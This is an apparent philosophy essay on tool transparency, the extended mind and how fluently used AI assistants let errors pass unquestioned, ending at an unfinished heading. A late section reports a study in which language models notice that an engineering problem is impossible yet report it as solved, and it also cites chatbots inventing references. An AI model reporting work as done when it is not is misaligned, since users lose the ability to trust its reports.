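Norman, in *The Invisible Computer* (1998), brought the aim to the consumer market. Donald Norman, a design researcher who had worked at Apple, wanted companies to replace the general-purpose personal computer with "information appliances", each suited to one activity, and to keep the technology out of sight. Norman (1998), in *What's Wrong with the PC?*, a chapter of the book, took the fuel gauge as an example. Drivers don't really want to know how much fuel is left, he argued, but how far they can go. A computer in the car can work this out:

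range = fuel remaining × recent distance per unit of fuel

With 20 litres in the tank and recent driving at 15 kilometres per litre, the display would show 300 kilometres. This is more useful than a needle at the halfway mark. Unlike the needle, though, the figure depends on the road ahead being like the road already driven, which may not be true for a driver about to cross a mountain pass. Norman's display corrects itself during the drive, since the range falls when the car starts to use more fuel.

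Norman also wanted warning lights that come on only when needed, and ideally early enough for the driver to act. Interface designers who took up the ideal often left out such qualifications. Wheeler cites Wendt's 2013 observation that designers tend to associate "invisible" with efficient and "visible" with cumbersome, and quotes the philosopher Alva Noë's remark that noticing a doorknob at all may be a sign of bad design. A doorknob can safely go unnoticed because people soon notice it if the door won't open.

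### The argument from agency

Andrada and colleagues offer a philosophical argument for the designers' aim. By *agency* they mean the exercise of a person's capacity to do things. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

1. To act fluently, a person needs to keep attention on the task.
2. Attention is limited, so attention spent on a tool is lost to the task.
3. A tool that demands notice takes up attention.
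4. A tool that demands notice therefore reduces what its user can do.

They apply this to writing, where an unresponsive, obtrusive or just unfamiliar program can stop a writer from following a thought through. They see no reason why AI tools should be different. They claim only that using a tool effectively requires some transparency-in-use, not that the user must be unaware of everything about it.

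The first premise is compatible with the evidence that experts often think about what they are doing, because they may be thinking about the task. The second premise is too strong, because a driver can hear the engine, and a carpenter can feel the hammer's handle, with little or no harm to the work. The argument therefore still holds against tools that force users to notice them, but not against tools that users can merely perceive.

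The conclusion also depends on what the task is. Opening the lease interrupts the manager if the task is to send a letter, but reading it is part of the work if the task is to give the tenant proper notice. The argument gives designers a good reason to stop a tool from drawing attention to itself, but not a reason for users to avoid checking what the tool has written.

Andrada and colleagues also suggest that a tool needs some transparency-in-use to be trustworthy, since people do not want to keep checking equipment that works well. This explains why people come to trust a tool, but whether it deserves their trust depends on how often it is wrong and how much the errors matter.

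### Driving and planning the route

Because people do more than carry out tasks, Andrada and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between *basic agency*, the capacity to act, and *strong agency*, the capacity to reflect on oneself, evaluate and regulate what one does, and organise projects over time. A person using technology exercises basic agency by performing a task with a tool, and strong agency by reconsidering and changing their relationship with it. Transparency-in-use mainly supports basic agency, while reflective transparency mainly supports strong agency.

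Andrada and colleagues again use the example of Google Maps. Suppose a woman needs the map on her phone to find her way to a hospital in a town she doesn't know. While she is driving, it should show her the next turn and not much else. They think a program that obtrusively announced changes to the route or the road conditions would probably be very dangerous.

The same woman has different needs the evening before the drive. She may want to know why the program recommends the ring road, how good its predictions usually are, and whether she can make it avoid tolls. Explanations and settings give her more control at this point. During a smooth drive, nothing prompts her to wonder whether the program chose the route well.

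Andrada and colleagues warn that the two forms of agency may be more closely connected than the distinction implies. The example supports this, since the settings she chooses at the table determine which turns she makes the next day.

The two occasions are harder to separate in the manager's work. The manager can plan ahead to some extent, such as by setting the assistant to consult the lease before every draft. But a wrong notice period appears in a particular letter, and the manager needs to question it while writing to the tenant.

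### When an interruption costs more

The argument from agency is especially strong for disabled people, and Andrada and colleagues note that it shows why accessible technology matters. A cane that kept drawing its user's attention would make it harder to cross a street. Wheeler points out that sensory-substitution devices give someone blind from birth a new sense rather than replacing a lost one, so a device that forced its user to notice the vibrations would take that sense away.

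The same warning can also burden one user more than another. Suppose an assistant puts a notice above every draft saying that AI makes mistakes. A sighted manager can glance past it, but a blind manager using a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud, has to listen to it or give a command to skip it. If the notice takes six seconds to hear, listening to it on forty letters a day takes four minutes. For someone who operates a computer with a single switch, even closing a confirmation box may take several steps.

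Yet disabled users may also be harmed more when the technology fails without warning. A blind person who uses a phone to read the dose on a medicine bottle may have no other way to read it at that moment. The burden of interruptions is therefore a reason to make warnings rare and specific, and to make checking easy in other ways, but not to remove warnings altogether.

### AI products that recede

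A chatbot in its own window resembles the butler that Weiser disliked, but many AI products now come closer to his ideal. Writing and programming tools suggest a continuation at the cursor, and the user can accept it with one keystroke. Background assistants sort messages and prepare drafts before anyone asks. Other products take notes during meetings or put an assistant into glasses or a pendant.

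Automatic notes provide the benefit Weiser hoped for, because people in a meeting can focus on one another instead of writing. Like his self-writing diary, they can also contain mistakes that no one notices. Unlike the people who were listening, a colleague who missed the meeting can't check the notes against memory.

How easily a product goes unnoticed depends partly on its interface. Wheeler expects people to notice a system they talk to, such as Siri or Alexa, but thinks they could easily overlook the source of information that a head-mounted display projects into their field of view. He describes a "cognitive assistant" that James Kozloski of IBM had patented and that might be worn on the body. It would monitor its owner's activities, learn their patterns and predict what the owner needed to know, then either supply the information or give a prompt to help the owner remember it. The property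 manager can read "two days" in a draft without thinking, but a prompt such as "notice period?" would leave the manager to recall the answer or look it up.

Cyborg Nest sold the North Sense, a small device that attaches to the chest with piercings and vibrates when it faces magnetic north. Wheeler reports that Liviu Babitz, of Cyborg Nest, described sometimes failing to feel the vibrations after wearing the device for several weeks, although it was working. A maker's account of its own product is weak evidence, but this one matches what users of sensory-substitution devices report.

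### The maker's interest and the user's

In the 1990s, Norman thought commercial pressure was working against unobtrusive technology. Customers who were happy with their word processor had no reason to buy another, so companies had to keep adding features to make money, even though users wanted simpler tools. He reported that Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997.

A company that earns its money from subscriptions, usage fees or advertising has a reason to avoid interrupting people, since it gains when they keep using the product. Users often don't want to be interrupted either. A garbled draft is bad for the manager, who has to rewrite it, and for the company, which may lose a customer. Their interests differ when nobody notices an error. The wrong notice period harms the tenant and the manager, while the company loses nothing unless someone traces the mistake to its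 assistant. A prompt to open the lease would help the manager, but it might make a rival product without the prompt seem faster.

Andrada and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies deliberately entice people to rely on systems that change their abilities, or withhold information to protect a competitive advantage or steer users. They do not show how common this is, and a company may have good commercial reasons to do the opposite. A firm selling legal software, for instance, might win customers by making every citation easy to check.

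Continued use therefore doesn't show that an assistant is as unobtrusive as its users would want. A better test is whether they would still choose so few interruptions if they knew how often it was wrong and what the consequences were. Knowing this, the manager might well accept silent spelling corrections, but would probably want a prompt before promising a tenant a notice period.

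## Whether a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind

In the debate over the extended mind hypothesis, some philosophers hold that a tool can be part of a person's mind, but only if the person uses it without noticing it. A prompt to open the lease would take the property manager a little time, and this view implies that the interruption could also change where the manager's mind ends.

### Otto and his notebook

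*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape ninety degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, not just to put it in place.

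Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant turned the shapes, we would call the turning part of the player's thinking, so we should say the same of turning them on the screen. The general rule, which philosophers call the *parity principle*, is that if part of the world works as a process we would readily count as cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

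Their best-known example applies this rule to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address and also goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notes guide his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

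An obvious objection is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about where the museum was after looking it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, as if we explained Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory.

They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

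- **Constancy:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- **Access:** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** He accepts an entry as soon as he retrieves it.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and wrote it down for that reason.

They regard past endorsement as debatable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory.

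By its third month, the mail assistant has most of these features. The manager uses it for every letter, has it open all day and accepts its drafts with hardly a thought. But it lacks past endorsement, because the manager had never accepted a notice period of one day. The assistant wrote that term into the letter on the afternoon the manager sent it. A new draft is therefore more like a page Otto has not yet read than like his notes. The manager's own notes on each lease would be a better candidate for extended memory.

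### Embedded cognition

Supporters of *embedded cognition* accept that people depend heavily on notebooks and phones, but think the mind stays inside the person. Wheeler illustrates the difference with the phone numbers stored in a mobile phone. If the phone is part of its owner's memory, losing it is like losing some neurons. If it only supports a memory that remains in the head, the loss may be distressing, but the owner's mental machinery is intact.

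Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, describe this as a dispute about which of two kinds of relevance a tool has. A piston is part of the engine that drives a car, while a smooth road affects how the car moves without being part of the engine. The two sides disagree about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, like the piston in the engine, or only affects it, like the road.

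Otto's need for the notebook does not settle whether it is part of his mind, because a car also needs a road, and the road is not part of the car. Robert Rupert, as Wheeler reports, argues that psychology should distinguish the lasting parts of a person's cognitive system from the changing outside factors that sometimes combine with them. He thinks the lasting parts all turn out to be in the body.

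### The claim that mind-extending tools go unnoticed

Transparency-in-use appears to offer a way to tell parts of the mind from mere aids. Andy Clark has long used it this way, though with varying confidence, and Smart and colleagues trace his position through several works. In 2003 he treated tools that are almost invisible in use as the better candidates for becoming parts of the mind. In 2005 he used transparency to answer the objection about Otto's belief, saying that Otto consults the notebook automatically and without deliberation, as Inga consults her memory. In 2008, however, he wrote that experience is "no more than a clue" to whether a mind is extended. By 2015 he was arguing that the more Otto thinks about the notebook's reliability, the less it works like biological memory, which people do not usually scrutinise as a process.

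In *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, Thompson and Stapleton (2009) make the stronger claim that a tool must be transparent to be part of the mind. They take the enactive approach, which explains the mind through how a living body sustains itself. They say that pens, scissors, cars and computers ordinarily just extend what people can do, and that the body *incorporates* a tool only when the person experiences the world through it, as a practised cane user does.

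Under Thompson and Stapleton's "transparency constraint", something outside the body counts as part of the cognitive system only if it functions transparently in the body's dealings with its surroundings. Skill with a tool is not enough. Sweeney Todd is an outstanding barber, but he may never experience the world through his scissors as Edward Scissorhands does. Thompson and Stapleton ask to what degree Otto experiences his notebook as an object, rather than assuming that it meets the constraint.

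Wheeler starts from the claim that a tool must be transparent, meaning it goes unnoticed in use, to be part of the mind. He does not defend this claim, but finds it in *New humans?* (2018), where Carter, Clark and Palermos write that mind-extending tools should normally "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers of deliberate, conscious, slow, careful, agentive attention". They compare such tools to party guests who get in without constantly having to show their invitations. Wheeler reads this as making transparency necessary. Taken literally, though, the remark is about normal operation and rules out only constant checks, so a user may still check the tool now and then.

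Hauser and Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, give a fuller argument for the claim. They draw on a theory by Rick Grush and Alison Springle, in which the brain's internal models link neural signals to their causes. When someone first wears a sensory-substitution device, the model links a signal to the device on the skin, and the wearer has to infer that there is a chair ahead. With practice, the model comes to link the signal directly to the chair. The argument then runs:

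1. The parts of a person's mind lie on the person's side of the boundary between self and world.
2. If a person can use a tool only by attending to it as an object, the tool lies on the world's side.
3. A tool that a person can use only in this way is therefore not part of the person's mind.

The second premise is the weak point because it infers where the boundary is from where it seems to the user to be. Clark warned in 2008 against using how things seem to us to argue that we are or are not extended.

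### What would follow for checking

If a tool belongs to the mind only while its user does not notice it, a person's mind grows and shrinks during the day, and Wheeler accepts this. The assistant would be part of the manager's mind while the letter-writing went smoothly, but not when the manager stopped to inspect the assistant. A designer who built in regular occasions for inspection would be designing against the tool becoming part of the user's mind, which is what Wheeler recommends for some smart tools.

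The manager would not necessarily lose speed or accuracy as a result, because an embedded tool can be as useful as an extended one, but the tool would lose moral standing. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. This matters a great deal if someone takes Otto's notebook, but much less if the manager's employer cancels a software subscription.

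The manager can check a letter against the lease without inspecting the assistant, so this kind of check conflicts more with automatic endorsement than with transparency. Smart and colleagues explain that endorsement matters because, if Otto reads "53rd Street", suspects a mistake and goes somewhere else, we can no longer tell from the notebook what he believes. They suggest that transparency has seemed important partly because a person who does not notice a notebook is less likely to question its entries.

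The parity principle allows for occasional doubt. Inga may wonder whether the museum is on 53rd Street or 51st and look it up, but her memory would still count as part of her mind. If Otto's notebook is judged by the same standard, automatic endorsement must mean only that he usually accepts what he reads there. A manager who accepts most of an AI assistant's drafts but always checks the notice periods could meet that standard for most of what the assistant writes.

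### Noticed bodies, brains and falling shapes

Critics of the necessity claim point to things that people notice but that still seem to belong to them. Andrada cites the philosopher Iris Young's account of how some women in industrial Western societies experience their own bodies as a burden, and therefore not as transparent. Andrada asks why a notebook should have to be transparent if even one's own body sometimes isn't. She adds that Otto must read and interpret his notes, which may require conscious attention.

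Andrada also considers young people who speak through speech-generating devices. Users of these devices communicate 15 to 25 times more slowly than people using natural speech, and they experience time in conversation differently. She argues that we will misunderstand such experiences if we expect extended abilities to feel like unaided ones. Her argument is a good reason not to use effortless speech as the standard for everyone, but it does not show that the devices are parts of their users' minds. The example of the burdensome body has the same limitation, since something can be part of a person's body without being part of the mind.

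Facchin, in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, argues that internal cognitive resources can fail to be transparent in use, so by parity external ones can too. Hauser and Naeem report that one of his cases comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Surgeons move a man's brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio, and he then looks at his brain while still thinking with it. A person watching their own brain activity on a monitor raises the same problem. If noticing a resource were enough to remove it from the mind, these people's brains would stop being part of their minds when they observed them.

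Facchin's other main example is Tetris. Players plainly attend to the falling shapes, yet turning them is one of the standard cases of extended cognition.

Smart and colleagues also object that being a component does not in general depend on transparency, since engineers can establish that a piston is part of a car's engine without asking how anyone experiences it. They note that some researchers think spiders' cognition extends beyond their bodies, although nobody knows what a spider experiences, if anything. They also imagine a "zombie" Otto who has no experiences but uses his notebook exactly as Otto does. If the entries explain his behaviour equally well, it is hard to see why he should lack Otto's beliefs.

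The piston is the weakest of these examples, because parts of a mind might have to meet a condition that parts of an engine do not. Zombie Otto is harder to dismiss, because Clark and Chalmers defined Otto's belief by what the notebook does and asked why the experience of retrieving information should affect whether that information is a belief. Someone who accepts their reasoning needs a further argument for requiring transparency.

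Smart and colleagues also explain why transparency might seem to matter when it does not. If a pen breaks during a long multiplication, it attracts attention, but it stops being part of the calculation because it no longer writes, not because the person notices it. We say that someone can do long multiplication when they use pen and paper fluently, but when they struggle, we think about whether they can use the tools. On this view, transparency accompanies the skill that leads us to credit people with abilities, but does not itself make a tool part of the mind.

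### Using a tool while looking at it

Hauser and Naeem think the critics have misunderstood what transparency requires. In their view, a tool can be transparent even when people attend to it, as long as their use of it doesn't depend on that attention. Someone who uses a calculator fluently thinks about the sum, while a beginner also has to think about which buttons to press and how to read the screen. Hauser and Naeem call the sum the *content* and the physical features of the calculator its *vehicle properties*. A person uses the calculator transparently if they can get the content without working through the vehicle properties as a separate task.

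They apply this to a scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor. She is attending to her brain, but she was already thinking with it before she sat down, and watching it does not change how she thinks with it. If the monitor showed someone else's brain instead, she would clearly be using her own brain transparently, and the two situations might feel exactly the same to her. Since transparency concerns experience, she must be using her brain transparently in both.

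But if she uses the display to learn to suppress her alpha waves, a rhythm of brain activity, her success depends on attending to her brain as an object, so she uses it opaquely in this task. Her brain is still part of her mind because many other processes run through it and most remain transparent. Hauser and Naeem therefore ask whether a particular process, rather than a whole object, is part of a person's thinking.

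External devices can work in the same way. A practised user of a sensory-substitution device may stand before a mirror and perceive the device on their own forehead. They are then attending to the device while perceiving through it, without inferring anything from its buzzing. Wheeler had already suggested something similar about the brain, which he thought could be transparent and visible at the same time.

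Hauser and Naeem distinguish two processes in Tetris that use the same screen. Slotting a shape into place requires attention to the shape, but turning it to see how it looks from another angle may not. They suggest that a skilled player does the turning transparently, though they admit that only further experiments could support this. It also seems hard to separate the two by experiment, since the player looks at the same shape for both.

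Their account allows for occasional inspection in another way. If extension concerns lasting states, such as Otto's beliefs, then it depends on how a person is disposed to use a tool. Someone who is disposed to cycle to work may still take the bus one morning. Similarly, Otto could stop to study his notebook's binding without losing the beliefs recorded in it. Opaque use interrupts extension only on a moment-by-moment account like Wheeler's, and even then only for the process that depends on that use.

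This convincingly answers the brain and mirror examples by showing that someone can attend to a tool and still use it transparently. It does not establish that transparency is necessary, because zombie Otto has no experiences and still seems to have whatever the notebook gives the real Otto. That disagreement is about whether belonging to a mind depends on experience or on function.

### An assistant asked about its own answer

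Suppose the manager becomes suspicious of the draft and types, "Where did you get one day's notice?" The manager is now using the assistant to examine something it wrote earlier. If typing the question and understanding the reply take no separate thought, this resembles the case of the device in the mirror, because the manager attends to the earlier answer without noticing the present use of the assistant. On Hauser and Naeem's account, the assistant can remain part of the manager's mind while the manager asks the question.

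The manager might instead have to think about how the assistant works, and open a new conversation so that the old draft does not influence the reply, for example, or keep rewording the request until the assistant quotes a clause. Success then depends on attending to the assistant as an object, much as the scientist attends to her alpha waves. That process would be opaque, although the manager could still use the assistant transparently to write the rest of the letter.

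The mirror comparison also shows that examining a tool through the tool itself can leave its faults undetected. If some of the vibrators in a sensory-substitution device are dead, the user may miss a chair in one part of the room and the same part of the reflection. Likewise, an assistant that has not opened the lease may reply that one day is the standard period, and the manager may accept this as readily as the original draft. The manager would then have used the assistant transparently and examined its answer, but would still have the wrong notice period.

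Hauser and Naeem's argument therefore removes one supposed obstacle to checking a tool's output. But a tool can meet their conditions and still give false output, because the conditions concern how a person uses it.

### Whose mistake it is

If a tool can be part of someone's mind, its errors can be that person's errors. Clark and Chalmers accept this in the case of Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. They say that Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street, so the error in his notebook is a false belief of his.

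Wheeler extends the thought to AI by imagining a wearable system that classifies the situations its owner meets and guides the owner's behaviour without being noticed. The system might classify people and events differently than its owner would. Wheeler argues that if it is part of the owner's mind, its classifications are among the owner's unconscious beliefs, and presumably count as such when others judge the owner's conduct. However, he treats going unnoticed as necessary but not sufficient for a tool to be part of the mind, so an unnoticed classifier is only "on the way" to being part of its owner.

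The wrong notice period is not a good example of such a belief. Before the draft appeared, the manager had not formed the view that one day was enough, and might have answered "I'd have to look" if asked. Clark and Chalmers say that answers like this count against treating outside information as a person's belief. After reading and accepting the draft, the manager may well have held the belief in the ordinary way, inside the head.

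The assistant's overnight sorting of messages is closer to Wheeler's case. Suppose it regularly marks complaints about heating as "not urgent", and the manager answers messages in the sorted order without thinking about the labels. The manager then behaves like someone who believes that cold flats can wait. But if the manager would say at once that a cold flat is urgent, the labels conflict with what the manager sincerely thinks. This makes it less clear that the belief is the manager's, but it does not rule out Wheeler's description, because people's unconscious attitudes can also conflict with their stated views.

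An outside company can also change the labels, which raises the question of whether a software update on Sunday night gives the manager different beliefs on Monday. Clark and Chalmers raised a similar question about someone tampering with Otto's notebook and gave no definite answer. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this strange result, since the manager never accepted the new labels, but it would also exclude most of what a generative assistant produces.

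We can assess moral responsibility without settling whether a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a tool is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of the *agent*. The second question depends partly on whether the person is in control or is being manipulated. Their standard conditions for responsibility include the ability to regulate one's behaviour in light of moral reasons, and they allow that a mistake can excuse someone. The manager had the lease and could have opened it, which bears on the manager's responsibility to the tenant whether or not the tool was part of the manager's mind.

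If Wheeler's description is right, a manager who questions the sorting is questioning their own judgement. The manager can still check the sorting, because people can test their own judgement against outside evidence. Someone who suspects they favour certain tenants can go through old letters and compare how long each tenant waited for a reply. Similarly, the manager can check the assistant's labels by counting how many of last month's heating complaints it marked as urgent.

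## The argument that an unnoticed assistant is harder to question

The property manager can check the assistant's sorting by counting last month's heating complaints, but has to think of doing so first. Wheeler and Heersmink and colleagues give reasons to expect that people who use an AI system fluently will not think of it. Neither work sets the reasoning out in steps, but together they support this argument:

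1. To question an output, a person has to attend to it as a claim from a source that may be wrong.
2. When a tool is transparent in use, its user attends to the task.
3. What normally brings the user's attention back to the tool is a breakdown.
4. Many errors of AI systems cause no breakdown.
5. These errors therefore tend to pass unquestioned.

The conclusion is about whether anyone starts to question an output, not how hard it is to check. Opening the lease, for example, takes no longer in the third month than in the first week.

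### The classifier and the wrong date

Wheeler's version starts from an experiment that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. Their neural network had learnt to sort pictures into cars and everything else. When they changed the pixels of some car pictures too slightly for people to notice, the network classified the altered cars as not cars. Engineers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler suspects that similar errors would then appear elsewhere. He concludes that these networks may classify things differently from the people who rely on them.

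Wheeler's wearable classifier would run on a network of this kind and project its results into the wearer's field of view. A practised wearer would act on them without noticing where they came from. Wheeler accepts that wearers will catch some odd classifications before any harm is done, but he thinks it just as likely that wearers will miss subtle changes, such as changes in how they classify other people, until it is too late to put things right.

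Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, gives a more everyday example. The iCart was a supermarket trolley whose handle display put each product into one of three health categories, and it changed shoppers' behaviour. Wheeler imagines a successor that has learnt its categories from data and shows them as colours. He argues that shoppers would follow its odd classifications as well as its sensible ones without noticing.

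These examples depend on what the user already knows. Anyone looking at a car would be puzzled by a label reading "not a car", but a shopper holding an unfamiliar cereal has no opinion of its nutritional value to compare with a green light, even if the light is large and annoying. The experiment also shows only that networks can diverge from human judgement. Szegedy and colleagues made their pictures specifically to cause such errors, so we cannot infer how often a device would go wrong in a supermarket.

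Heersmink and colleagues use an example from early March 2023, when ChatGPT gave one of them 1815 as the year Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. A footnote reports another answer from the same month, 1802. By July 2023 ChatGPT gave 1502, so the example doesn't show what assistants get wrong today. But the sentence with the wrong date was as short and clear as a correct one would have been.

A user might read such a sentence in a state that Heersmink and colleagues call *interactional flow*. Once the interface is familiar and the replies are easy to read, one question leads to the next until the user loses track of time. Most of the answers are right, which adds to the user's trust. An obviously false or strange answer can interrupt the flow, but many readers would see nothing wrong or strange about 1815.

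### Monitoring below awareness

The first step assumes that questioning requires conscious attention. But Clark (2015) argues in *What "Extended Me" Knows* that people can keep track of a source's reliability without being aware of doing so.

Clark adapts an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man called Temp learns the temperature of his room from a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken. His beliefs are still true because a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. In Clark's variant, the helper takes Wednesdays off, so a second person, Temp2, gets false readings that day. Her brain gradually links the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen with bad information. On Wednesdays she still looks at the thermometer but no longer takes in what it shows, and she is never aware that she distrusts it.

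Clark explains this with *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. It weights each source by its estimated *precision*, the inverse of its variance, and so relies less on vision in fog. In the simplest case, two estimates x and y with precisions p and q combine into

(p·x + q·y) / (p + q)

Suppose the thermometer reads 25 degrees while Temp2's skin suggests 30. If her brain gives the thermometer nine times the weight of her skin, she arrives at (9 × 25 + 30) / 10 = 25.5 degrees. If her brain reverses the weights on Wednesdays, she arrives at 29.5.

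The same mechanism may not protect the manager from a falsehood that reads well. Temp2's brain can learn only because the false readings have effects that reach her and come with a cue, the day of the week. Suppose that one draft in a hundred contains a wrong term, and that the manager eventually hears about one in five of these. At forty drafts a day, she would hear of an error about once every twelve or thirteen working days, after some 499 drafts that seemed fine. She might come to feel uneasy about notice periods if the errors all concerned them, but errors scattered among dates, names and sums would give her no cue to learn.

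A long run of good drafts may even make matters worse, because the mechanism that lowers the weight of a bad source also raises the weight of a good one. Clark gives the example of the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask, viewed from a modest distance, appears to bulge outwards like a real face. People have seen so many faces that their expectation overrides the visual evidence that the mask is hollow. In the same way, a manager who faintly remembers that this lease is unusual might trust a confidently worded draft over that memory.

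An example in Naeem's *Is a subpersonal virtue epistemology possible?* shows what such monitoring would miss. If a room is at 27 degrees, readings of 25 and 125 are both false. A reading of 125 conflicts with much else that a person believes, such as that water boils at 100 degrees and that they are still alive, while a reading of 25 conflicts with nothing. One day's notice is an error like the reading of 25, since it is an ordinary term in a lease. Naeem adds that someone who is hungry and thinking about what to cook might glance at 125 and not notice that error either.

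Her main objection to Clark is that the brain estimates precision everywhere, including in processes that form no beliefs, such as detecting the edge of a kitchen table while walking round it. She therefore doubts that estimating precision amounts to using a source responsibly. Even if it does, Temp2 only stops relying on a bad reading and does not learn the right temperature or that the thermometer needs mending. Clark himself gives this further role to conscious thought. When a calculator's answer is far from a rough estimate, a person can ask whether the device is faulty or whether they typed the wrong number.

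The first step is right about scrutiny, which involves testing a claim or deciding for a reason not to test it. But it is wrong if it means that the person must feel doubt each time. A manager whose doubts in January led her to compare every notice period with the lease may be doing so out of habit by June and still catch an error.

### Interface, source and content

A newspaper editor working in familiar software reads every word of an article and may not think about the software all morning. This is transparency-in-use, and it doesn't stop the editor from questioning the article. The argument's second step, that attention goes to the task, can therefore be true without supporting the conclusion, because the task may be to find mistakes.

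At least three things can go unnoticed when someone uses an AI assistant:

- **The interface:** the window, the keys and the movements needed to work them.
- **The source:** the fact that an AI system produced the text, and what it had to go on.
- **The content:** what the text states.

The examples of the hammer and the mouse support the claim that people stop noticing an interface with practice, but they offer little support for the other two claims. Representational transparency does not hide the content either, since a student who easily understands "the lecture starts at 9 AM" may still wonder whether it starts at 10.

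Losing sight of the source matters more, because a sentence's source can be a reason to doubt it. The manager would read "one day's notice" differently after remembering that the assistant had not opened the lease. Still, a person can question content without thinking about its source. A magazine's fact-checker looks up every date, no matter who wrote the article.

A reader can also pay close attention to content without questioning whether it is true. An editor cutting an article from 800 words to 600 may weigh each sentence for length and rhythm, and shorten the one about the Mona Lisa without checking the date 1815. Similarly, the manager checks whether the draft is polite and answers the tenant's question, but not whether the notice period is correct. The second step should therefore say that in fluent use, people often read content for some purpose other than judging its truth, and stop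 thinking about its source.

### Why a false sentence does not break down like a hammer

The third step also looks different when the tool produces claims. Wheeler points out that breakdowns come in degrees. A skilled driver can compensate for a slightly weak clutch almost without noticing, while a recurring engine fault may force a mechanic to think hard about how the engine works. Breakdowns in using an assistant vary in the same way. The manager may replace an odd word in a draft as easily as the driver adjusts to the clutch, without thinking about the assistant that chose it.

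When a hammer's head wobbles, the carpenter looks at it and finds the loose wedge, so the disturbance leads to the discovery of the fault. In Heersmink and colleagues' account of a chatbot, the user first recognises that an answer is false, then pauses, wonders why the system gave it, and perhaps begins to doubt its other answers. This breakdown can help the user question the other answers, but it cannot explain how the user discovered the first error, since that discovery caused the breakdown.

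A user who waits for a breakdown before questioning anything will therefore catch only errors that are already recognisable. But other things can prompt a check. A tenant may write back that the lease requires two days, a colleague may ask where the figure came from, or the office may require someone to initial every notice period. The third step is plausible only for cases where nobody has arranged such a prompt.

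### Errors that disturb nothing

The fourth step needs evidence that current systems make errors that are easy to miss, since they make far fewer errors than ChatGPT did in March 2023. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes repeated tests on engineering problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them consistently across three runs. The first run alone did not clearly separate the two models, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped.

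The difference between one run and three matters for how users learn to trust an assistant. A user who checks an answer and finds it right has tested only one run. The assistant may answer the same question wrongly next week, in equally confident prose.

*EarthRecord* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another field. Each model answered 226 questions about satellite imagery three times. Six leading models each got between 11 and 28 questions right in only one or two of the three passes. These errors are easier for a user to catch, since asking again may produce a different answer and raise doubt. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 13 questions but was wrong all three times on 20. Repeating one of those 20 questions would help only if the wrong answers differed.

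The engineering study found that models can detect that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. The user may then receive a normal-looking report with no hint that the problem was impossible.

This evidence shows that good current systems make quiet errors under test conditions, but not what share of errors in everyday use are quiet. Errors are also much easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others. A misspelt command stops a program from running, but nothing stops a letter with the wrong notice period from being sent.

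### What experts notice

Whether an error goes unnoticed also depends on who is reading. Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard for a short essay on the extended mind with references. ChatGPT cited a 2018 article by "B. Hutchinson" in *Philosophical Psychology*, and Bard cited a 2012 book by "J. Sutton and P. Levy" from MIT Press. Neither work exists. Heersmink, who works on the extended mind, could see this almost at once. He knew that John Sutton and Neil Levy are real philosophers in the field who have never published together. To a student, the familiar surnames and respectable publisher would have made the references more convincing.

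So the same output can be a breakdown for one person and a silent failure for another, and the fourth step must specify for whom an error causes no breakdown. Heersmink and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that someone without knowledge of a topic cannot detect such errors. A student can search for the book, but nothing in the reference suggests doing so.

Expertise protects people less than it appears to in this example, because they often ask an assistant about things they don't know. The manager is an expert on letting flats and would spot a draft that told a tenant to repair the roof, but couldn't tell from general expertise that this lease says two days and not one. Experts also have to apply what they know, and someone skimming the fortieth draft of the day may not.

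### Four kinds of assistant

AI assistants differ in what their users are likely to overlook, though the argument covers them as a single kind of tool. The table shows a typical pattern, based on how the products work rather than on measurements of their users.

| | Interface | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | Soon familiar | Hard to overlook | Read as an answer |
| **Text suggestions** | Merges with the writing | Easily forgotten once accepted | Read as one's own sentence |
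| **Automatic notes** | Out of mind while people talk | Known to the person who approves the notes, perhaps not to later readers | Skimmed at once or read much later |
| **Background agent** | Usually out of sight | Known but seldom thought about | Often just a short report |

### Chatbots as quasi-others

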